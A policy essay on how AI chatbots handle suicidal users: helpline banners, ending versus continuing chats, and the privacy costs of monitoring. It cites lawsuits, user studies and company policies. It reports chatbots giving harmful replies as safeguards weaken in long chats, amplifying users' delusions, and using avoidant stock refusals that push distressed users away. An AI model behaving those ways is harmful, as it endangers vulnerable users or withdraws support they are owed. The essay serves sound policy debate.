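A banner that shows where to find help can feel like a brush-off. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan, and that how a referral is made matters as much as the referral itself. They describe a method for training ordinary people to help in a crisis, called Question, Persuade, Refer. The helper asks about suicidal thoughts, persuades the person to accept help and then tells them where to find it. A banner does only the third step. The chatbot's reply would have to do the first two, and a banner can't make up for a reply that does them badly.

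Saltz and Leibowicz also cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where a provider connects the patient with the next source of care, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* calls on companies to provide such handoffs to crisis services. A banner is closer to an electronic referral. But a chatbot that introduced the user to a counselor and explained the situation would have to share information about the conversation, giving up some of the privacy that makes notices attractive. Some people also avoid helplines because they fear being held in a hospital against their will, so a banner with a phone number directs them to a service they are afraid to use.

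Repeated banners create a different problem. A novelist who works with Claude for six hours a day could see about three banners a day, or 300 over a hundred days of writing. She can dismiss each with one click, but if she becomes suicidal the following winter, the banner that appears will look like the 300 she has already dismissed. The formula above treats the harm of each notice as separate, so it leaves out what may be the main harm of a needless notice, which is that it weakens a later one. The two-hour pause reduces the repetition but creates a small risk. Someone who dismisses a banner while mildly low and feels much worse 40 minutes later won't see another, and will depend on Claude's reply or on remembering the directory.

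Showing notices readily could also burden helplines. If 1% of the roughly 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate called one, that would be 12,000 calls a week from a single chatbot's users. Anthropic already warns that callers may have to wait. Google has promised helplines around the world $30 million over three years, which should help, but $10 million a year is a small amount to divide among so many countries.

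Critics may also suspect that notices are mainly meant to protect the company. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* connects the timing of Google's changes to the growing number of lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), for the chatbot Pi, cites the California law that requires companion chatbots to have such a protocol. ThroughLine tells businesses that its service protects "their users and brand reputation". A helpline number works equally well whatever the motive for showing it, but a company that only wants to protect itself has little reason to make the number easy to reach or to find out whether anyone calls it. Character.AI's extra clicks might be a sign of that, or just of poor design.

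Chatbot makers reply that a notice is an offer. OpenAI calls its message "a gentle check-in", and Anthropic tells users they can dismiss its banner if it isn't relevant. Claude's banner also accompanies a reply that Anthropic has trained to be supportive. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers and found that it offered crisis resources when testers signaled a crisis, and persisted when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. Common Sense Media was less impressed by the conversation around the resources, and concluded that a general-purpose assistant can't reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere.

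This is a good answer to the complaint that a single unneeded banner does harm, but a weaker one to the worry that people will have stopped noticing by the 300th. Companies could only settle that question with data. Anthropic writes that it regularly reviews its detection systems, but its protocol gives no figures on how often people dismiss the banner or open the directory, or whether they respond less after seeing it many times. Publishing those totals would not expose anyone's conversation. If people stop noticing, Anthropic could show a smaller notice to someone who keeps dismissing the banner during obvious fiction, and save the full one for when the writing stops sounding like a story.

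## Whether the chatbot should stop the conversation or keep talking

When a chatbot shows a helpline banner, the user can still keep talking to it. Some people think the chatbot should end the conversation, because a user who can no longer talk to it is more likely to turn to a person. Others think that going silent at that moment is one of the worst things a chatbot could do.

### Four measures that are easy to confuse

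Calls for a chatbot to "refuse" or "shut down" can mean four different things.

The mildest option is to refuse one request, such as one for self-harm instructions, and continue the conversation. A refusal can also be partial. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method under which the model may give a partial or general answer when a detailed one could be unsafe.

A template reply is a fixed message the chatbot sends instead of responding to what the user wrote. It typically states that the chatbot cannot help and that the user should call a helpline. The user can keep typing but may get the same message again.

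Ending the chat closes only that conversation to new messages, while banning the account shuts the person out of the service. When OpenAI described its safeguards in August 2025, it mentioned bans for users who plan to harm others, but not for users at risk of harming themselves.

The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why it matters whether a chatbot refuses a request or ends the conversation. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines argue that OpenAI could have stopped their son's conversations about suicide because it already did the same for copyright. They call the copyright measures "hard refusals" in one paragraph and "automatic conversation-termination safeguards" in the next. If ChatGPT refuses to print song lyrics, the user can still ask for something else, but not if the chat has been closed. So if OpenAI refuses copyright requests without ending the chat, the comparison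 supports firmly refusing requests about suicide methods, but not ending the conversation.

### The case for stopping

The Raines want a court to make OpenAI end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm. They asked for this in their original suit (Los Angeles Times, 2025) and again in their amended complaint in October 2025. Elsewhere in the amended complaint, they ask for termination over "self-harm content", which is much broader. It could end a conversation with a woman who mentions that she hurt herself ten years ago and has been well since.

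According to the family's amended complaint, summarized in *News Alert* (2025), OpenAI dropped a stricter rule on conversations about self-harm. From 2022 to 2024, OpenAI's published guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse these conversations with a line such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, according to the family, it also removed suicide from the category of content that ChatGPT must never produce. They believe OpenAI did this to keep people using the product.

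More charitably, OpenAI may have told ChatGPT to stay in the conversation so that it would not abandon someone in distress. The Raines acknowledge that the guidelines also allowed ChatGPT to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources. The old rule called for ChatGPT to refuse, so restoring it would not by itself end any conversation.

Still, the argument for stopping doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. Part of it is about exposure. Safeguards can weaken in very long conversations, as OpenAI has acknowledged. Even without any such decline, more replies mean more chances for a bad one. Suppose that each reply has a chance q of being seriously harmful, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful reply in n replies is then

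1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is one in 10,000, a conversation with 20 replies carries a risk of about 0.2%. Someone who gets 300 replies a day for a week faces a risk of about 19%. The value of q is invented, but the number of replies is realistic, since the Raines report that their son sent more than 300 messages on one day in his final weeks. If safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, q rises and the total risk grows faster.

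This is a good argument for limiting very long conversations, but a weaker one for ending a conversation as soon as suicide comes up, which may be only three messages in. A company could instead cap the length of every chat, or start a new chat that carries over a short note about the risk. ChatGPT already suggests a break during very long sessions, though users can ignore the suggestion.

Supporters of stopping also worry that the chatbot takes the place of other people. The Raines report that their son's daily use rose from under an hour in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. According to *News Alert*, the share of his chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 17% in April. These figures are consistent with ChatGPT deepening his isolation, but also with him getting worse for other reasons and turning to ChatGPT more as he did. Telling these explanations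 apart would require a comparison with similar teenagers who had no chatbot, or had one that stopped the conversation.

There is some evidence that long conversations can make things worse. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) describes a study of transcripts of 19 real conversations in which chatbots amplified people's distorted beliefs. Some of the users then took dangerous actions. A chatbot that ended such a conversation would at least stop agreeing with the user. But the study was about delusions, not suicidal thoughts. Agreeing with a delusion strengthens it, whereas a suicidal person may need someone to listen without agreeing that death is the answer.

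Lastly, a firm stop might push the user towards other people. OpenAI's defense in the Raine case unintentionally lends this argument some support. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company, in a court filing, denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A supporter of stopping could reply that a chatbot gives the user little reason to leave if it is still available after each referral. An opponent could conclude instead that repeating a referral doesn't make it work, and the figure is consistent with both explanations.

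The best version of the proposal combines ending the chat with handing the user over to a person. The Raines write of "automatically ending and escalating dangerous chats", and want OpenAI to notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. Closing a chat without alerting anyone can leave a teenager alone in the middle of the night. Notifying a parent at the same time brings in another person, provided that the alert arrives promptly and the parent is safe to tell.

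If the chatbot stops the conversation without a handover, the user has to find someone to help them. The Raines also cite a September 2025 open letter from a group of clinicians, which recommends an immediate message to anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts. In the letter's template reply, the chatbot tells the user that it isn't human, that it can't provide the support they need, and that they should contact someone they trust or 988. The wording the Raines quote doesn't require the chat to end.

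### Two companies that built a stop

Anthropic has given Claude the ability to end a chat, but not as a way to handle crises. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the feature is for extreme cases in which a user is persistently abusive or keeps making harmful requests. The company introduced it mainly out of concern for Claude. Anthropic doesn't know whether its models have any moral status, but in tests before release Claude showed what looked like distress when users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or if the user asks it to.

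Anthropic also tells Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. So Anthropic had already built a way for Claude to end chats, but chose not to allow it in the situation where the Raines most want a chatbot to stop. The exception can be hard to apply because the same person may be both abusive and in despair. A drunk man who has insulted Claude for an hour may also mention that nobody would miss him, and Claude might end the chat if it doesn't take that remark seriously.

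When Claude ends a chat, the user can't add messages to it but can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. That suits a feature for abusive chats. A stop meant to send people to a friend or counselor would have to last longer. In practice, that means locking the account for some time, which is closer to a ban, and the user could still open another company's chatbot.

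Character.AI went further, restricting a whole age group without trying to detect anyone's distress. In October 2025, after several lawsuits, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its AI characters by November 25, though they could keep their accounts. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the company would first limit them to two hours of chat a day and then lower the limit.

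A rule like this avoids several of the problems with ending a chat in response to a crisis. Teenagers don't lose a chat for admitting they feel suicidal, so they don't learn to hide it. There is also no conversation in which safeguards could weaken over time. But the rule also applies to the great majority of teenagers, who were in no danger, and to some for whom a character was good company. It also requires the company to know who is under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) found that child-safety advocates praised the ban while others questioned how the company would check ages.

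Adults may now lose their chats too. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) connects the filing to lawsuits by families whose children died by suicide or harmed themselves. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company promised to keep the platform running while it looks for a buyer, but it will wind the platform down if no suitable bid arrives. A shutdown would end every conversation, including those in which adults have told a character things they have told nobody else.

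### The case for continuing

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument against stopping in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*. They object to "avoidant design", in which a chatbot readily discusses ordinary sadness but answers a question that suggests danger with a blanket refusal or a standard hotline referral. They accept that this protects users from unreliable advice, but they think its main purpose is to protect the developer from lawsuits, and that it withdraws support when the user needs it most. A teenager who has never confided in anyone before may take a stock referral as a sign that talking was a mistake.

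A company can have a self-interested motive for either policy. Refusing to continue protects it in court, while continuing the conversation keeps the user on the product, which is what the Raines accuse OpenAI of wanting. We can't infer from these motives which policy is safer for the user.

Kaveladze and colleagues propose the community helper, or gatekeeper, as an alternative. Community helpers are teachers, religious leaders and other people without clinical training who learn to notice a crisis, calm the person down and connect them with help. They don't treat the person's illness, but they do more than hand over a phone number and leave. Question, Persuade, Refer, the method that Saltz and Leibowicz recommend, comes from the same tradition.

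Suppose a nurse comes home from a night shift and types that she can't see the point of being here next month. An avoidant chatbot says it can't help with this and tells her to call 988. She replies that she called a crisis line last year and it didn't help. The chatbot apologizes and gives her the number again, and she closes the laptop.

A chatbot that followed the community-helper principles would first investigate the warning signs by asking her directly whether she is thinking about suicide and whether she is safe tonight. She answers that the thoughts come after bad shifts and that she has no plan to act on them. The chatbot fits its response to that answer and asks what happened on this shift before it mentions any service, because the second principle is to engage with the person before and during a referral. It also talks about suicide openly and calmly, which Kaveladze and colleagues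 include as a way to reduce stigma.

The chatbot then tells her that it is a program still under development, that a trained person would be more reliable, and what happens to the things she types. When it turns to the referral, it asks what put her off the crisis line and whether anyone at work would understand. She names a colleague, and they draft a text message to him together. If she is willing, the chatbot also offers initial support, such as writing a safety plan or practicing a helpline call so that the next one feels less daunting. If she had said she might act tonight, it would have recommended emergency care, even if she objected.

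The second conversation goes well partly because it is invented. It depends on the nurse telling the truth about tonight and on the chatbot judging her answer sensibly, but a real chatbot may not reliably judge her answer or refer her to help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help. Unlike a chatbot, a human helper can also drive the nurse to a clinic or sit with her until her sister arrives. The first conversation is harsher than what OpenAI and Anthropic now aim for, since both train their chatbots to respond supportively as well as to refer people to help.

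Kaveladze and colleagues acknowledge some of the difficulties, giving the example of a young person whose chatbot has spent months playing a zany alien friend. It would be jarring if the alien suddenly became a serious helper, but wrong to handle a crisis in character. They leave this for users and clinicians to work out with designers. Until that happens, this problem is a fairly strong reason to treat role-playing apps more strictly than general assistants. The paper's proposal covers adults and older adolescents, with tighter safeguards for younger children. A 16-year-old would presumably count as an older adolescent, so the two sides disagree directly about a user of Adam Raine's age.

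Seven of the proposal's 14 authors worked for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, during at least part of the writing, and Microsoft Research supported the work. Two others work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention. Another has been an unpaid adviser to Koko, which supplies Claude's safety plan. The authors disclose these ties, which matter most for their recommendation that governments shield developers from liability if their products follow agreed guidelines for crisis support. Microsoft would benefit from that protection. The idea may still be sound, because companies that fear a lawsuit over every imperfect conversation will probably prefer the template. But it would also remove some of the pressure that led companies to improve their safeguards after the Raines sued.

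If the chatbot keeps talking, the nurse also gives up more privacy. To help her choose someone to text, it has to learn about her colleagues, her past experience with helplines and how safe she is tonight. It would collect much less information if it refused immediately.

### What users say about being turned away

For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people aged 17 to 60, in eight countries, who used chatbots for their mental health. Most used Inflection AI's Pi. Many valued the chatbot as a safe place for their feelings, but a majority found that scripted warnings or redirections to professionals disrupted this. Li, an 18-year-old in the United Kingdom, felt that being rejected after showing strong emotion was like having "lost your last chance to talk to people". A.D., a 25-year-old American, began to avoid whatever had made the chatbot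 flag his message.

Anna, a 24-year-old in the Czech Republic, told a chatbot that calling her local crisis line hadn't helped. The chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional, and she had to argue with it before it would comfort her. Because it kept replying, her complaint about its template response isn't evidence about the effects of ending a conversation. Ending it might have felt worse to her, or might have led her to talk to a friend.

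A chatbot that keeps talking may still be of little use when a person feels worst. In the same interviews, Anna also said that it didn't work when she was at her lowest and everything seemed bad. Richard, a 27-year-old American, had tried chatbots more than 50 times and concluded that they didn't help him during intense emotions.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the problem "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and proposes a "compassionate completion standard" to address it. It argues that a refusal meant to prevent physical harm can cause psychological harm, which may then raise the physical risk. This is plausible, but the user complaints it quotes closely match those Siddals and colleagues collected, so the paper adds a theory and very little new evidence.

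The other important study, *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 53 American adults about one memorable time when they had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians. About 60% of respondents reported doing something afterwards that research supports. Roughly 22% used a coping skill the chatbot suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One respondent called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge" because it steadied them until they could phone their therapist in the morning.

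None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and then went to sleep. From such accounts, Ajmani and colleagues conclude that people often aren't ready to act on a referral when they get it. They recommend "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps the user pick one person to contact and work out what to say. They add that these conversations may be unsuitable when somebody needs immediate help.

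The survey also offers evidence on whether ending a chat would lead people to seek help from others. About a third of respondents had no professional or peer available at the time, a third feared judgment, and a quarter didn't want to burden anyone. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. These people might well not have turned to anyone else if the chatbot had ended the conversation. But most respondents had tried reaching out to friends in other crises, and only 7.5% never had. Some of them might have called a friend if the chatbot had been unavailable.

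The experts were less enthusiastic than the users about open-ended talk. One, who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, warned that reassurance, however kind it seems, can feed the compulsion to seek more of it. Ajmani and colleagues also want chatbots to recognize when someone keeps returning in crisis and avoiding other people, and to encourage that person to seek human support. They would not cut off access, but they share the worry about dependence that motivates the Raines.

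We can't estimate from either study how often safety messages do harm, because the samples are small and people chose to take part. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit, so their respondents were probably more inclined than most to look for help. Nearly 80% were satisfied with the conversation they described, but people who had a bad experience may not have wanted to spend 45 minutes writing about it, and the study could not include anyone who had died. Only four of the 53 respondents said they turned to the chatbot because of active suicidal thoughts. This makes it less surprising that nobody called a helpline, and makes it risky to apply the 60% figure to people in the greatest danger.

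The survey is also weaker evidence for the community-helper proposal than it may appear, because all ten of its authors are among the 14 people who made the proposal. Another survey, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, also found that negative experiences were uncommon, but cautioned that a chatbot may not improve users' condition even if they find it helpful.

No published trial appears to have compared stopping the conversation with continuing it. The closest is a 2025 randomized trial, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*. It tested a mental health program that generated its replies, with several layers of safeguards, alongside one with rule-based replies. No serious adverse events occurred, and every generated reply passed a safety review. But the safeguards operated together, so the trial couldn't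 isolate each layer's effect, and the researchers suggested a later study to do so.

Current evidence modestly favors refusing dangerous requests while continuing to talk. Users' accounts of how it feels to receive a templated reply while in distress are at least consistent, whereas there is almost no direct evidence that closing the chat sends people to friends or counselors. The case for ending the chat is strongest when the conversation is very long, the chatbot's replies have started to get worse, and a person is ready to take over.

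## The case for watching less

Alerts and helpline banners depend on software that checks what people type. Some privacy advocates, crisis lines and critics of psychiatry think companies should do much less of this. They argue that many people confide in a chatbot because nobody else is listening or because nobody else will find out, and that monitoring takes that privacy away from everyone to reach a few.

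### Who wants less monitoring

Trans Lifeline, a US crisis line whose operators are all transgender, contacts the authorities only if the caller asks, if there is a credible threat to somebody else, or if child-abuse laws require it. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* reports that callers often ask, "Are you going to call someone if I tell you how I'm feeling?" Many have told operators that without this promise they wouldn't feel comfortable talking about anything, even about walking the dog.

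Trans Lifeline's *Crisis Hotlines & Transgender Callers* (2023) reports that most hotlines send responders without the caller's consent when they presume an imminent risk, and that most of their policies forbid staff to tell the caller. In Trans Lifeline's 2015 survey of about 800 trans people, roughly 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. The survey covered one community with particular reasons to fear the police, so the figures don't describe chatbot users in general.

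Trans Lifeline promises not to call anyone, but a person stays on the phone with the caller, whereas a chatbot company that made the same promise would leave the user talking only to software.

Still, some people may want to talk to software first. A writer for the LGBTQ magazine Pride describes chatbots as a "nonjudgmental presence that listens when few others will", though the writer prefers a licensed therapist. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) reports that some British abuse survivors first used ChatGPT to put their experience into words and then phoned a support service themselves, so nobody had to alert it on their behalf. Monitoring also affects many people. A Bipartisan Policy Center survey cited in NPR's story about Rottenberg found that 3 in 10 American adults use digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health.

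Piers Gooding, a law professor who studies disability, worries about who gains power from such tools. *AI Technologies Likely to Entrench Exploitation of Service Users*, an article in Mad in America, a webzine critical of mainstream psychiatry, connects his analysis to "historic patterns of institutional control over mental health service users". Someone who has been hospitalized against her will may not feel reassured that a company is watching for signs of crisis.

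Other critics blame lawsuits for the increase in monitoring. *OpenAI's Answer to ChatGPT-Related Suicide Lawsuit* (2025), a post on the technology blog Techdirt, argues that companies facing liability for a user's death will respond by watching and reporting users. The post was partly unfair to OpenAI, whose August 2025 statement limited police referrals to threats against others. But within nine months OpenAI had introduced alerts to parents and to adults' trusted contacts, so the prediction of more monitoring was a good one. The post also argues that society should accept that people have agency, including the agency to end their lives. That is much harder to accept for a 16-year-old, or for an adult whose wish to die may pass within hours.

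The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) makes a similar point about violence. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, he warned that making chatbot companies responsible for reporting private conversations to the police would encourage "heightened corporate surveillance". A company can't report what it hasn't looked for, so a duty to report tends to oblige it to monitor conversations too.

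### What monitoring collects

A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, so defenders of monitoring can fairly say that a second program scoring the same text reveals nothing to anyone. The privacy objection becomes stronger once the company keeps the score or shows the conversation to a person.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the published policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Google warns users of this in the interface. Companies can keep conversations that staff have reviewed for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores for up to seven. If that applied to a suicide flag, a student flagged at 19 could still have a score on file at 26. Christakis worked from public documents, so his study shows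 what the companies allow themselves to do, but not how often their staff read chats.

Having people read conversations is the hardest part to judge, because it also protects users from false alerts. Christakis recommends that companies tell users, where feasible, when a conversation goes to a reviewer. Before any review begins, OpenAI already warns Trusted Contact users that an alert may be sent.

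### OpenAI's safety summaries

Safety summaries, the notes ChatGPT carries from one conversation to another, are a different kind of record. OpenAI introduced them in May 2026 because a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after an earlier conversation about suicide. ChatGPT can use a note to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest a safer alternative. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long to use it.

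The 39% improvement in safe responses about suicide and self-harm across separate conversations was measured on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The improvement for harm to others was 52%. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates or specify whether these are relative gains. If half the responses to suicide cases were safe before, a 39% relative gain would raise the share to about 70%, while a gain of 39 percentage points would raise it to 89%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

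Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying. An average of 4.34 could mean that 34% of notes scored 5 and the rest scored 4, or that 67% scored 5 and 33% scored 3, in which case many more notes would have substantial mistakes.

Suppose a playwright drafts a monologue for a suicidal character, and the note records the feelings as her own. A week later she asks about her father's medication and gets a guarded answer with a helpline number. She can't tell why, and she may conclude that ChatGPT is being difficult. A note can also wrongly record a real disclosure as fiction, and ChatGPT may then be less cautious than it should be.

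The playwright could correct the mistake in a minute if she could see it. OpenAI's announcement mentions no way for users to read, correct or delete a note, and OpenAI promises only to keep notes for "a limited time". Some secrecy may be justified, because a person intent on self-harm might delete a correct note. But OpenAI could let users read and dispute a note without letting them erase it immediately. Letting users dispute notes matters more if the notes ever influence alerts as well as replies, because then the playwright's father might hear about a crisis that she invented.

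### How the records could hurt people

Critics' most obvious fear is a data breach. The second part of Christakis's study (2026) lists earlier exposures of chatbot conversations through open databases, sharing features, trackers and stolen login details. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* criticizes Meta for publishing people's chats with Meta AI on a public feed. A company that kept everyone's chat history would risk a breach even if it monitored nothing. Monitoring adds to that risk by sorting the conversations, so a thief who stole the flagged ones would have a list of suicidal users without having to search a billion chats.

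Courts and the police can also demand records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warns that the police and opponents in lawsuits will eventually ask for whatever a company keeps on its users. EFF argues that American police need a warrant for chats. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2026) supports treating prompts and replies as the contents of communications under US law, like the text of an email. But a warrant doesn't always concern one suspect. Christakis describes a possible "reverse-prompt" warrant, which would ask a company to identify everyone who had typed a particular thing.

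For most people, divorce is a more likely threat to privacy than a police investigation. If a mother tells a chatbot that she sometimes wishes she were dead, her husband's lawyer may ask for the conversation in a custody dispute months later. She may have been in no danger, and the conversation may even have helped her.

An abusive partner may not need a lawyer to get someone's chat log, because he could find it on their laptop, as a friend found Rottenberg's. Alerts add another risk, because the company may contact the wrong person. Trans Lifeline's *Why to not call the police on trans people in crisis* warns that emergency responders often reveal young people's gender identity to their families, leading to abuse or the loss of a home. An alert that mentions only self-harm doesn't directly disclose a young person's gender identity, but the conversation it starts at home may reveal it.

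### Crisis Text Line and Loris

The fear that a company will reuse people's words for something else has a well-documented example in Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit that lets people in distress text with volunteer counselors. It needed to store the messages so that one counselor could take over from another and a texter could return days later. The researcher danah boyd, a founding board member, described what followed in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022).

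The organization first used old conversations to train new counselors. Boyd thought it would be unethical not to, because better training would help future texters. It also used them to improve software that moved the most urgent texters up the queue. Then it removed identifying details from conversations and gave outside researchers controlled access to them. Boyd knew that texters hadn't really agreed to research, since people in a crisis don't read the terms of service.

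Crisis Text Line's founder then proposed selling training to businesses, and the board let her start a separate for-profit company, Loris.ai. Neville (2025) explains in *When Help Isn't Fully Human* that Loris was to build customer service software. The nonprofit kept a significant share in the company and shared scrubbed data with it under an agreement modeled on the one for researchers. Some board members saw a way to fund the crisis line. Boyd voted in favor because she hoped that teaching more people these skills would reduce the need for one.

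When reporters publicized the arrangement in January 2022, Crisis Text Line at first defended it. In *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, it stressed that it didn't sell or share personally identifiable data, and cited EPIC's description of it as "a model steward of personal data". EPIC objected that the praise came from a discussion of academic research and had nothing to do with Loris, according to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022). Within days, Crisis Text Line ended the agreement and asked Loris to delete the data, adding that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. Boyd wrote that, knowing what she knew by then, she would not have voted for the company.

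Critics objected because people had written to a stranger in desperation, and their words had helped to build a customer-service product. The complaint didn't depend on a leak or on anyone identifying a texter, so removing the names doesn't answer it. But a ban on all reuse would also have a drawback, since the same stored messages helped the line reach people at greater physical risk sooner.

Chatbot companies face stronger temptations to reuse sensitive data than Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit, did. Christakis found that all five providers train on consumer chats by default, and that OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026, with personalization that can draw on past chats. OpenAI rules out using safety summaries for general personalization, but it has said it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber risks. That would not necessarily involve reusing anyone's notes about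 suicide, but Crisis Text Line also expanded its uses of data one reasonable step at a time.

### Altman's case for privilege

Sam Altman wants the law to keep some chatbot conversations out of court. In July 2025 he said that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, and that OpenAI might have to produce their conversations in a lawsuit. Quartz reported that he called this "very screwed up" and argued for the same concept of privacy that applies to conversations with a therapist.

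Privilege is a rule that lets people keep certain confidential communications out of legal proceedings. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognized a federal privilege for psychotherapy, reasoning that patients won't speak frankly if they fear disclosure. Altman can argue that the same fear keeps people from being frank with ChatGPT. But the court was protecting treatment by a licensed professional, and ChatGPT isn't one, which weakens the comparison.

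His concern about lawsuits is well founded. Lubbe and Epstein (2025) wrote in *The Nation* that in May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to retain all ChatGPT user queries, despite its privacy policies. Christakis reports that in December a federal court ordered the company to give opposing lawyers 20 million conversations, almost all from users who had nothing to do with the dispute.

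Courts have shown little sign of creating the privilege themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* (2026) describes a criminal case in which the defendant used an AI tool to prepare about 31 documents, some outlining his defense strategy. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to treat them as privileged. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* argues that he was wrong about a separate protection for trial preparation, which can cover material that people write for themselves. Even if he was, that protection wouldn't help someone writing about suicide with no trial to prepare for.

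Altman's proposal could stop the husband's lawyer from getting the mother's conversation, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from scanning it, showing it to a reviewer or writing to a relative. OpenAI could limit all three without waiting for a new law.

Much would depend on who held the privilege. In therapy, the patient holds it, and a representative can usually waive it after the patient's death. Under the same rule, the Raines could still use their son's conversations in their case against OpenAI. If the company could invoke the privilege itself, it could hide the best evidence of what its product had written.

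### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is to make monitoring opt-in. Trusted Contact already makes alerts opt-in, and a stricter version would require consent for scanning too. Opt-in monitoring would respect people who want to be left alone, but would miss those who don't consider the question until they are in crisis. It suits banners especially poorly, since people who expect to need one may already know where to find help.

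Detection could instead run on the user's device, which would score her messages and show a helpline notice without sending the score to anyone. The company would usually still receive the conversation, because its servers produce the chatbot's replies. It would find it harder to learn how often the detector missed someone in crisis, and a model small enough to run on an old phone might miss more people.

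Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Incognito Chat in May 2026, which doesn't save messages and processes them in a secure environment that Meta can't see into. The chatbot can still respond to what the user types, so it could presumably suggest a helpline, but no reviewer can check whether the user is in danger. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* notes that closing the app removes the session's context, so if someone returns the next night, the chatbot has no record of the earlier conversation, which is what safety summaries are meant to provide.

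Storing nothing also leaves no evidence. Laura Reiley learned what her daughter had told ChatGPT because the log still existed months later. Without it, she might have been spared some pain, but she would know much less about how her daughter died, and OpenAI would have escaped some deserved criticism.

One compromise is to have software look for patterns across conversations without letting people read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes such a system for business customers, called Private Safety Processing. Automated checks run on content that the customer stores or encrypts with its own keys, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Customers can choose to share more if they want to appeal. However, OpenAI reserves the right to retain and review flagged content from specific customers, after written notice, to investigate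 or prevent severe risks.

OpenAI designed this for misuse by businesses, not for suicidal ChatGPT users. A consumer version would work well for showing helpline notices, because the software can do that without anyone reading the chat. It would work badly for alerting relatives, because OpenAI would have to either contact them based only on a classifier's output or ask the user to release the conversation to a reviewer, which someone hiding a suicide plan would probably refuse.

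Christakis's proposal, "Sealed Mode", would give health and wellbeing conversations a separate space with no training on chats, no advertising, strict limits on storage and as little human access as possible. He also wants to keep safety monitoring, which will be difficult because tighter limits on storage and human access leave the company less able to help the users who most need someone to step in.

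Keeping records briefly sacrifices less safety than keeping none. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a 30-day retention rule that Anthropic set for business customers using its most capable models, and later decided to soften. If suicide flags were kept for a similar period, they would usually last through a single crisis, but they would not show that somebody gets worse every winter. The limit would also stop protecting users' privacy if a court ordered the company to keep the flags.

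Audits could check whether companies keep any of these promises without weakening detection much, but they are easy to do badly. EPIC based its praise for Crisis Text Line on a conversation about its policies, with no technical review. Meta offers public logs so that outsiders can verify its secure processing, but TechRepublic reports that a security firm examined 40 sections of the log in May 2026 and found 30 still at their starting point and 10 not set up at all. This doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats, but it raises doubts about whether outsiders could check. To measure missed suicide risk, someone would also have to read real conversations or persuade users to donate them.

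### The people a company doesn't see

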